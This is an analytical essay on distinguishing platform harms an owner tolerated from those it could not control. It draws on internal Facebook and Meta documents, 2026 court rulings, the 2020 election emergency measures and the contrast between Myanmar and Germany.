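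A factor that affects only one of the hidden variables distinguishes the two groups. Suppose a new fine raises willingness but not ability. If the greedy group's willingness rises from 20% to 60%, it now stops 54% of its harms. The helpless group was already nearly always willing, so even at 100% willingness it stops only 20%. According to *bivariate probit with partial observability*, a documentation page for the statistics software Stata, the model is particularly hard to estimate when both equations use the same factors, and the data may then not determine the answer at all. A larger sample would not solve that problem.

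This requirement is hard to meet because a fine large enough to change the directors' minds may also lead them to hire engineers. The company then becomes more able, as well as more willing, to stop the harm, and the new engineers account for part of the jump from 18% to 54%. A drop in harm within days of a penalty is better evidence that the company had been unwilling to act than a drop three years later, because a company can change its mind in a week but will seldom develop a new technique in that time.

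## Read the internal record: what the owner knew, tested and refused

Internal documents and sworn testimony can show whether an owner was unwilling or unable to stop a harm, because they sometimes record that someone proposed a change, someone measured its effect, and someone with authority rejected it. Five questions cover most of what to look for in such a record.

- Did the owner know? The warning has to have reached a person who could order a change.
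- Had anyone tested a fix, and what effect did it have?
- Did anyone estimate what the fix would cost?
- Who refused it, and on what ground?
- What did the owner do instead?

If a fix worked in a test and the chief executive then rejected it, that is strong evidence that the company tolerated the behavior, while several fixes that failed in earnest trials point to behavior it could not control. The reason for a refusal may suggest what would have changed the owner's mind. What the company did instead also matters, because companies often adopt a weaker measure that resembles the one they rejected.

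### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the "meaningful social interactions" formula as a sacrifice, saying that passive viewing was bad for people and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a fuller reshare. In tests that August, time spent did fall, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

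Facebook soon received warnings about the formula. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a top Facebook official to complain that the formula rewarded his most divisive posts. He had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's researchers came to similar conclusions. In April 2019 two of them reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased the negative share of its posts from half to 80%, and that the team blamed the formula.

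After linking misinformation to reshares, Facebook's data scientists worked on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore appear high in a user's feed because strangers were likely to argue about it later. Early tests showed that weakening this part for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing the idea but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

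For posts outside civic and health topics, the memo answers most of the five questions. Zuckerberg knew about the problem, and a similar fix had worked on a narrower set of posts. He kept that narrow version but refused a broad launch because it might reduce engagement. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much engagement Facebook stood to lose by controlling the problem. The memo establishes only that Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests of a similar change for political posts.

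A second fix involved how Facebook weighted emoji reactions. From 2017 it counted each one, including "angry", as five likes, so a post with 500 angry reactions could outrank one with 2,000 likes.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced what happened to that weight. A staff member warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in spam and abuse. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. By that July, staff were circulating a proposal to count several reactions as a single like or as nothing. One employee considered this easier than identifying toxic comments. Management blocked the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out" and that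 the company had preferred not to treat one emotion differently from another. In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

The fix turned out to have almost no downside for Facebook, which had gone without it for more than a year after it was proposed. An observer reasoning from persistence alone would infer that controlling the harm would have hurt Facebook more than the harm itself did, but the company seems to have refused the fix on principle before it knew how much it would lose. The behavior still counts as tolerated, but a fine would have been a clumsy remedy, since a proper experiment in 2019 might have been enough.

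The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, thinks the angry emoji has had too much attention, and its arithmetic is sound. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction, "angry" supplied about 2 billion points a week against 55 billion from "love", which is under 2% of the three emojis' total. The weight can't have made the whole feed angry, but it could have lifted the posts where angry reactions clustered, which were the ones the data scientists worried about.

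Merrill and Oremus describe a case in which an owner could easily have mistaken a bug for a limit on its control. When a program flagged a post as bad, Facebook could halve the score that ranked it in the feed. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no cap and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. The missing cap was the problem, but anyone who had looked only at the results might have concluded that demotion doesn't work on the most viral posts.

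Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That doesn't address the documents, which concern the feed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will always find ways to exploit any optimization and that an integrity team existed to find and limit the damage. His account fits 2018 and much of 2019 fairly well, when the company was still learning what its formula did, but not April 2020, by which time the integrity team had brought a remedy to the chief executive.

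### Private accounts for teenagers on Instagram

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also owns Instagram, where teenagers faced the more direct danger of contact from adults who were looking for children. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), by Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, cites an internal document of June 2019 in which Meta staff reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who win a child's trust to abuse the child. It also cites an October 2020 chat in which an employee wrote that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke the rules.

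An obvious remedy was to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that only followers they had approved could see their posts. In a court filing that became public in late 2025, lawyers suing Meta quoted internal estimates of the effects. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an article in the newsletter After Babel, reproduces an estimate that the default would have eliminated 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) reports that by 2020 Instagram's growth team expected the default to lose 1.5 million users.

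Dividing one by the other gives 3.6 fewer unwanted interactions a day for each user lost, or about 1,300 a year. The ratio is crude because the two numbers may come from different studies and unwanted messages range from nuisances to crimes. Still, the numbers show that the company had estimates of both the benefit and the loss of users. According to the filing, management shelved the default.

Meta released a narrower version in March 2021, under pressure, the plaintiffs say, from nearly every team except growth. It applied to new users under 16 and stopped adults from messaging minors who didn't follow them. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists these steps among the company's achievements and adds that Meta sent notifications encouraging existing users under 16 to switch to private accounts. Meta didn't begin placing teenagers in private accounts automatically until September 2024,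 a delay that a bipartisan group of senators later questioned in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office. For users aged 16 and 17, the change came about four years after the growth team's estimate.

In the meantime Meta offered tools that teenagers could switch on themselves, but few did. In a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, lawyers showed jurors internal documents that put adoption of Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, at 1.8%. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, conceded that Meta had not disclosed how few accounts used its safety tools, though he said the company later turned the features on by default. An optional tool with 1.8% adoption is a good example of a measure that looks like an attempt to fix a problem but takes the place of one.

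Mosseri gave a better defense on a related harm. In an internal survey, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing unwanted nude images on Instagram. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026), Mosseri said in a deposition that most explicit images are sent in private messages and that "a lot of people don't want us reading their messages." Privacy does limit Meta's ability to search for images, but it doesn't justify leaving teenagers' accounts public by default, because Meta can change that setting without reading any messages.

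If the filing quotes the documents fairly, the delay in making accounts private by default was tolerated behavior. Meta's staff knew about the contacts and estimated the benefit and the loss, and management chose a weaker version. Meta's later switch to private accounts makes it hard to argue that the default was impractical.

### What a verdict or a settlement establishes

Courts reached several decisions about Meta in 2026, most of them on issues other than the five questions.

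In March a New Mexico jury had to estimate how many people under 18 would have stayed off Meta's platforms if the company had properly informed them of the risks. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. That verdict concerns what Meta told people, and a company can mislead the public about a danger it cannot remove. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to one young woman, in a case about the design of their apps. That case bears more directly on control, but the verdict concerns one person's injuries, and juries don't publish their reasoning.

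Judges do explain their decisions. In August, after a further trial without a jury, Biedscheid decided that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which in law is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. He also found that Meta knew about the harm, but IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, points out that this finding was not strictly necessary. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires knowledge, but the older common-law version of the claim does not. Losing such a case therefore doesn't by itself show that the owner knew about the harm.

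The numbered findings are more useful than the result. Biedscheid separated two age-checking tasks that critics and companies usually treat as one. Users near 18 tend to have a driver's license or a purchase history, so he thought Meta could establish their age easily. Users near 13 have little of either. He also found that the federal children's privacy law restricts the data Meta may collect, which hinders its efforts to train software to recognize these younger users. He called Meta's own proposals for this group "far from ideal or sufficient" but accepted them because the state's alternatives were worse. In this one judgment about one company, separating adults from older teenagers looks achievable, while keeping out twelve-year-olds looks hard, partly for legal reasons.

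The largest sum came from a settlement. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, and the Oakland trial was in its second week when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That is roughly one month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta settled before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so no jury weighed the evidence. Meta denies the allegations and any liability, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Companies settle strong cases as well as weak ones, because a trial risks an enormous penalty and embarrassing testimony.

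A settlement can still be evidence of what a company will be able to do. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the deal, reports that Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and offer them a chronological feed of posts only from friends and accounts they follow. Within a year, the age checks it buys from other firms must mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults. Meta's lawyers probably wouldn't have signed these terms if its engineers had called them impossible. But Meta may not meet them, and a promise made in 2026 doesn't prove that the same accuracy was available in 2018.

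### Whether a safer design was feasible

American product law has a test that comes close to asking whether the owner had a workable fix. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product and would not have ruined its usefulness.

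The New Mexico case was about nuisance, but Biedscheid similarly distinguished targeted from blunt measures, using an analogy from Meta. A court may order a factory to stop polluting a town but shouldn't demolish the factory. He ordered Meta to keep teenagers' accounts private by default, never to recommend them to adults they aren't connected with, to silence notifications at night and during school hours, and to cap teenagers' use at 90 hours a month. Meta had already built some of these measures, which showed that those were feasible.

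Biedscheid refused to order changes to the ranking system. Narayanan, testifying as an expert witness, had said that Meta could optimize its algorithms for safety or long-run value and could ask users more often what they value. Biedscheid cited this with approval when he found that maximizing engagement "is not the only way such algorithms can be designed." But he rejected the state's proposed changes as vague. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. He added that restricting autoplay and endless scrolling on Meta alone could unfairly harm it while its rivals went unrestricted. None of these objections implies that a safer ranking system can't work. No court has ordered anyone to try the changes Narayanan described, so that part of the record remains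 untested.

Critics can fairly question the causal evidence. Meta's expert witnesses argued that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid preferred the state's expert Zachary Ward, who analyzed a 2023 survey and estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem because of social media. Ward adjusted for the other influences that the survey measured and also reviewed stronger studies. Still, researchers can't easily tell from a survey taken at one time whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use social media more, and his estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's. This uncertainty weakens some classifications more than others. We can say that an owner tolerated an epidemic of depression only if its product contributed to one. But Instagram's own software recommended children's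 accounts to predators, so the classification of that harm doesn't depend on what causes depression.

EFF objects to the burdens the safer design places on users. Every user in the participating states will have to undergo some form of age estimation, including adults who value anonymity. The agreement limits how often the system may mistake a teenager for an adult, but not how often it may mistake an adult for a teenager. Parents who supervise an account will see the names of everyone their child exchanges messages with. EFF also fears that state officials will use the content rules to keep teenagers from information about sexuality and abortion. These are also drawbacks of control, although they don't appear in the owner's accounts, and a company that refuses a fix because of them may be sincere. They apply much less to the private-account default, which requires nothing of adults.

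### Lawsuits and leaks select damning pages

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people who wanted to expose them. Haugen chose which documents to copy, reporters chose which to quote, and the plaintiffs' lawyers went through Meta's files looking for the worst. Tech Oversight and After Babel then chose from the lawyers' selection.

Suppose that one document in 10,000 is damning at a conscientious company, and one in 1,000 at a negligent company. Lawyers who obtain a million documents from each will find 100 damning ones at the first and 1,000 at the second, but a complaint that quotes 30 of them will read the same in both cases. A shocking email is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, because any large company that argues internally about safety will produce some, while a company that forbids such arguments may produce none.

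Selective disclosure distorts other kinds of document less. An experimental result means the same thing whoever leaks it, provided that the leaker hasn't held back contrary experiments. So does a record of a decision by someone with the authority to make it. Stepanov's memo is close to such a record, though it is her summary of what Zuckerberg said. Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president whom Tech Oversight quotes, said of his old colleagues, "I really think they don't care." That is his opinion of other people's motives, so it is weak evidence of whether the harms were tolerated or uncontrollable.

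Estimates also need discounting for the interests of whoever made them. A growth team has an incentive to predict a large loss from a change it opposes, and the angry-emoji episode shows that fears about engagement can be wrong. If the true loss from private accounts was smaller than 1.5 million users, there is a stronger case that the delay was tolerated.

Readers should also distinguish allegations from findings. The 5.4 million figure and the shelving of the default come from a plaintiffs' filing, which Meta's lawyers had not yet answered before a jury. The 26% figure comes from a judge's findings, made after both sides had called witnesses, though Meta has said it will appeal. The same caution applies to Meta's internal documents on scam advertising, which also became public through leaks.

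### "The algorithm did it"

Owners, like plaintiffs, choose their words carefully. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that, after the verdict, Meta said it was clear about "the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors". Saying that moderation is difficult helps a company in court and before legislators, where companies often argue that nobody can moderate billions of posts. Meta also sells advertising by promoting its ability to predict what each person wants and show them the right message. Both claims can be true, since predicting a purchase is easier than recognizing a predator, but a reader who sees only one of them will misjudge how much the owner controls.

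Biedscheid pointed out a contradiction in Meta's position. The company spent much of the trial explaining how persistently teenagers evade its safety tools, yet it expressed what he called "exasperated surprise" that they didn't use its AI chatbots as instructed.

Such pleas can serve as what Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), they define it as obscuring one's own moral responsibility by handing an action to a technology or process and letting it keep others from demanding an account of the results. The decision then seems to have no owner. One of their cases is Facebook's automated system for suggesting audiences to advertisers. Harari's sentence about algorithms that "decided" to spread hatred could launder Facebook's responsibility in the same way, although he meant it as an accusation.

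A charge of agency laundering doesn't settle whether the owner could have stopped the harm. An owner may be fully responsible for releasing a system, try to hide behind it, and still not know how to fix it. The charge gives a reader reason to look past the algorithm to the person who set the objective, and to ask that person the five questions.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll disputes the excuse on technical grounds in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He argues that software is never completely beyond understanding, because its makers built it for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose. Even if nobody can follow the calculations inside a model, people can examine its goals and design and compare its inputs with its outputs. Facebook's data scientists did this, and they didn't need to trace the prediction model's calculations to learn that angry reactions clustered on misinformation,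 or that someone had set the weight of five by hand.

Kroll's argument defeats the claim that an owner couldn't have known about a problem, but it is weaker against the claim that the owner couldn't have fixed it, since a problem can be measured precisely and still have no known solution. James Barnes, a former Facebook employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. That is believable about the launch, but it is no longer an excuse once the company's own researchers have explained what went wrong.

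An owner may also choose not to have such researchers. American courts treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This equivalence is misleading for classifying platform harms, because a company that never looked has not tested whether it could control the harm.

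Withholding a result is different, because the owner must already know it. Mosseri confirmed that he had never published an internal estimate that about 200,000 child users a day experienced inappropriate interactions. According to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018*, Instagram said on its public page on child endangerment that it was still working on the numbers. The estimate may have been too rough to publish, but the company can't claim that nobody had looked.

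Given all these incentives, a statement deserves more weight when it harms the person who makes it. American hearsay rules recognize this and can admit an absent witness's damaging statement when a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. The employee who wrote that demotions weren't working gained nothing by it. Meta's proposals to the New Mexico court also carry a little weight, because a company that offers a safety measure concedes that it can implement it. Meta would naturally offer cheap measures, so its proposals show the minimum it could do.

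It can be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. In 2018 Zuckerberg announced that people would spend less time on Facebook, which sounded like an admission against his interest. But managers inside the company were more worried that comments were declining and that users might leave than about time spent, and the new ranking formula helped with both.

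## Look for moments when the owner's incentives changed

Outsiders can see for themselves how an owner responds to an incentive change, whereas internal documents usually reach the public through people who want to prove something. An incentive change is an outside event, such as a fine, a boycott or a scandal, that makes a harm more expensive for the owner while the technology stays the same. In the terms used earlier, $v$ rises and $c$ doesn't. If the harm then drops, the owner was probably tolerating it. If it doesn't, the pressure may have been too weak, or the owner may have had no way to reduce the harm.

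Real episodes are messier than this, so an observer should check several things before drawing either conclusion.

- How fast did the change come? A drop within days suggests that the owner already had the means.
- How large was it? A company under pressure has reason to announce a measure whether or not the measure does much.
- Did the harm return when the pressure eased? If it did, the owner knew how to hold it down and stopped paying to do so.
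- Did the harm move? It may have gone to another product or country, as when Meta began verifying advertisers in Taiwan and some scam advertising shifted to other markets.
- What else changed at the time? Elections end and news moves on, and a harm can fall for those reasons alone.

The last check usually needs a comparison with something the pressure should not have affected. From 2021 Meta reduced the amount of news and politics in Facebook's feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages of 40 American news organizations with 21 others, such as Walmart's and the National Football League's. Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. If Facebook had been losing users, both would have fallen. Relative to the other pages, news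 lost almost 88% of its reactions (0.22/1.78 is about 0.12). The publishers had not cut back on posting. When Meta dropped the policy in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality sources.

Reactions only approximate views, but changes this large leave little doubt that Facebook could reduce the reach of a whole category of posts and then restore it. The measure was blunt and also hid reliable news. The 2020 election was a test of more precise control.

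### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

After the 2016 US election, Facebook faced years of criticism over Russian propaganda on its platform, and it began preparing for the next presidential election more than a year ahead. Its civic integrity team developed 63 temporary "break the glass" measures for an emergency. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023) lists the dates of many of them. Staff of the House committee that investigated the 2021 attack wrote it as a draft, which the committee never adopted.

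Several of the measures let the company act on weaker suspicions than usual. Under proportional demotion, for example, a post that a program rated 5% likely to be incitement was demoted by 5%. A "virality circuit breaker" held back links to unfamiliar websites that might carry misinformation. Another measure used Facebook's existing "news ecosystem quality" score for each news publisher to promote reliable outlets and demote unreliable ones.

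| Measure | On | Off | On again | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote likely incitement in proportion to the program's confidence | Oct 26 | Dec 3 | after Jan 6 | late Jan |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted fact-checked falsehoods | Nov 5 | Dec 3 | Jan 14 | Jan 29 |
| Lift high-quality news and demote low-quality news | Nov 7 | Dec 10 | Jan 13 | Feb 16 |
| Stop suggesting low-quality pages to follow | Oct 22 | Dec 10 | after Jan 6 | Feb 16 |
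| Stop suggesting political and civic groups to join | Oct 20 | never | | |

The news-quality change is the most useful for judging ability because it came so quickly. The score normally had little influence on the feed. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Pixel Envy's *After the U.S. Election, Facebook Adjusted Its News Feed*, employees proposed raising its weight in response to conspiracy theories about the vote, and Zuckerberg agreed several days after the election. The new weight was in effect by November 7, four days after the polls closed. Facebook needed no new technique for this and could have done it in any earlier month. Much of the rest of the package took over a year to develop, so it is weaker evidence of what the company could have done in, say, 2018.

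It is harder to tell whether the measures worked. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data, covering about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and the following February. Daily views of posts that had at least 100 reshares and that fact-checkers had rated false fell from around 50 million in July to nearly zero just before the election. They spiked the day after it, fell again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. The number of such posts grew about tenfold in early to mid-December.

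This looks like a harm that the owner could turn off and on, although the decline began in July and the emergency period began only around October 9. González-Bailón and colleagues think that moderation was generally getting stricter as the election approached and that the emergency measures accelerated the decline. They couldn't confirm this because Meta, which employed several of the co-authors, did not give the academic members of the team the details they requested about the measures. Trump was also still contesting the result in December 2020, which probably increased the supply of false claims just as the controls came off.

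Other measurements show smaller effects. Talaga and colleagues summarize an earlier study of 1.3 million desktop users, which found that the news-quality change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on those publishers' traffic from month to month. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, found that right-leaning pages kept their usual level of engagement in the 20 days after the election. The change could still have worked, because the score rated the quality of a publisher's journalism and many right-leaning pages may have scored well enough to be unaffected.

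### The dispute over the feed experiment

At the same time, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) were running an experiment on Facebook, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they randomly assigned consenting users either to the usual ranked feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. People with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's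 algorithm protects its users from misinformation.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had switched on the emergency measures in the middle of the experiment, which changed the comparison group's feed. In another Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources dropped by around 24% in the period from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021. Some of the protection that Guess and colleagues measured may therefore have come from these temporary measures.

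Rough arithmetic can give only a sense of how much of the ranked feed's advantage may have come from the emergency measures. If the untrustworthy share of the time-ordered feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59. Had the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78, an advantage of 22% rather than 41%. But the drop covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Averaged over all of them, it is about 13%, which puts ordinary ranking at 68 and its advantage at 32%. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation might have affected their estimate.

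On either figure, the ordinary ranking still showed people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed. Switching the ranking off, which critics often treat as the obvious remedy, would have made this harm worse. Facebook needed a targeted measure to improve on its normal feed, and Bagchi and colleagues' 24% is the best available estimate of what such measures could do at short notice.

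The original research team replied that it had compared the time-ordered feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, that its paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results, and that its conclusions stood. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, published the exchange with an editorial and said that no correction was warranted. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Thorp that the company had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

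Others were more critical. A preprint, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, argues that the reliability of the data is in doubt because the project's original publications did not explicitly mention the measures. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, note that exclusive access to Meta's data left little opportunity for replication, though they don't blame the academics, who had taken precautions. An owner that can change its system while outsiders are studying it can make the system look more controlled, or more benign, than it normally is. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this on purpose, and it had obvious reasons to act in November 2020 apart from the study.

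The experiment also found no significant change in polarization over its three months. That result concerns how feeds affect people and has no bearing on whether Facebook could control its feed. It also may not hold for other platforms. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which turning on the algorithmic feed seemed to move users' political opinions to the right. The effect persisted after they went back to a time-ordered feed.

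### Why Facebook withdrew the measures

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, gives the company's explanation in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He says that the company introduced temporary measures in response to signals such as spikes in reported content, turned some off gradually as the signals returned to normal, and left many in place through the inauguration. He adds that responsibility for the attack on the Capitol lies with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

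The committee's staff partly support his account. Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels by early December, and the company extended some measures several times because it was still worried about comments. It also had a good reason not to keep every measure, since a program that demotes posts on weak evidence buries many harmless ones. For hate speech, Facebook compromised. It had been demoting posts that a program rated at least 50% likely to be hate speech, and in December it made the rule permanent with a 70% threshold.

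Other decisions are harder to defend on these grounds. Facebook had withdrawn at least 34 of the 63 measures before the attack. On December 8 it turned off three of them early by mistake, including a freeze on comments in groups with high rates of hateful and violent speech. It left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious". When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff election on January 5, it answered that the measures were for national events. When employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, managers told them the changes had never been meant to be permanent, according to a *New York Times* story carried by Deccan Herald.

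Facebook brought many measures back within days of the attack and withdrew most of those again within weeks. It therefore had working ranking controls, used them when it feared a scandal, and turned them off when the fear passed. While they were off, Facebook was tolerating whatever misinformation they could have removed, though it is hard to say how much that was because their effect is uncertain.

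The "Stop the Steal" groups, which spread the claim that Trump's opponents had stolen the election, are a more complicated case because they involved real failures of control. The first gained more than 361,000 members in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it. Organizers rebuilt their groups from backups and used extra accounts to get around limits, and Facebook's automated systems couldn't detect a harmful group in its first two weeks, when such groups grow fastest. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that a software fault stopped Facebook from disabling hundreds of groups, pages and accounts for months, even though its own rules called for it, and that more than 10,000 groups received strikes once Facebook fixed the fault.

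But they don't explain what happened to the groups that Facebook had found. Its staff reviewed 321 of them in November and acted against 43. The company had no policy against false claims of election theft, so moderators waited for groups to break other rules. Brian Fishman, who led its work on dangerous organizations, told the committee's staff that a ban on such claims would have silenced a large part of the political right. That is a serious objection to a ban, but not to studying the problem. When Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of the civic integrity team, proposed a working group on it, Rosen refused. By Chakrabarti's account, Rosen said it would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

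The staff draft attributes most of this reluctance to fear of angering Republicans, rather than to the pursuit of engagement. If that is right, Facebook risked a scandal if it left the posts up and political retaliation if it took them down.

Facebook's interest in growth mattered too. One emergency measure limited how many people a user could invite to a group each day. This was relevant to the Stop the Steal groups, where 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations. An internal assessment found that the limit cut confirmed invitations by 16 to 29%, new memberships by 3 to 5% and daily active groups by 1 to 2%. It found no significant effect on the downstream metrics its authors cared about most, but noted that the limit had slowed 400 people in the original Stop the Steal group on November 4. An average over all groups could easily miss a benefit concentrated in a few dangerous ones. Facebook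 dropped the limit on December 16, 2020, and didn't complete the assessment until February 2021, so the assessment can't have been the reason.

The harm also moved within the platform. The platform reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly shared falsehoods, but it did not apply the same penalty to ordinary users until 2021. González-Bailón and colleagues found that users started 89% of the widely shared posts that fact-checkers rated false, and they think this difference in enforcement is the simplest explanation.

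### Myanmar and Germany

Facebook faced hate speech in both Myanmar and Germany in the mid-2010s, but under very different pressure. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, passed in 2017, required large platforms from January 2018 to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Platforms that systematically failed to comply could be fined up to €50 million. Myanmar's government had once blocked the site during a riot, but no authority there could threaten the company with anything comparable.

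*How Facebook Responded to Genocide in Myanmar vs. Financial Fine in Germany* (Thomas, 2018) contrasts Facebook's hiring in the two countries. The company hired 1,200 people in Germany to avoid fines. In April 2018, months after the Myanmar army had driven most of the Rohingya out of the country, Zuckerberg promised the US Congress "dozens" for Myanmar. According to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, the company had for years employed a single Burmese-speaking moderator for a country of more than 50 million people, and it had four by the end of 2015.

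That is one moderator for every 12.5 million inhabitants of Myanmar, against roughly one for every 69,000 in Germany. To match the German ratio, Facebook would have needed about 720. At $20,000 a year each, probably a generous guess for contract staff in the region, they would have cost around $14 million a year, while Facebook's annual profit reached $15.9 billion. The number of moderators measures effort and doesn't guarantee results, and Myanmar had far fewer Facebook users per inhabitant, but the gap is too wide for either point to explain.

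Facebook did have a genuine technical problem in Myanmar. Most phones there used a font system called Zawgyi, which stores Burmese letters under different codes from the international standard, so software trained on one kind of text misread the other. There was also little labeled Burmese hate speech from which a program could learn. In late 2017 Facebook's software found only 13% of the hate speech that the company removed in Myanmar, and people reported the rest. By the third quarter of 2018 Facebook put that share at 63%. (This is a share of what the company removed, and nobody knows how much it missed.)

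These figures suggest that a useful detection program didn't exist in 2016 and that Facebook could build one in about a year once it tried. The lack of one did limit what the company could do in the worst months. But local groups had been warning Facebook since 2013 and it had not started the work, so in this respect its control was untested before 2018.

The shortage of moderators is different, because hiring Burmese speakers required no new technology. Facebook had worked with local organizations to translate its rules and its system for reporting posts, but, by Kissane's account, there was no one to deal with the reports. Meanwhile, Facebook promoted a free, stripped-down version of its service through Myanmar's largest phone company, and its users there grew from about 7 million in 2015 to at least 15 million in 2017. Expanding into a country while leaving its reports unread is neglect,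 so this part of the failure was tolerated.

Facebook also left up the accounts of the people directing the persecution until outsiders named them. On August 27, 2018, the day United Nations investigators called for the prosecution of Myanmar's top generals, Facebook banned the army's commander and 19 other people and organizations. It removed 52 pages and 18 accounts, which together had almost 12 million followers. Facebook did not need language software to close a general's page, and the speed of its response shows that it could have closed these accounts a year earlier, before the worst of the killing.

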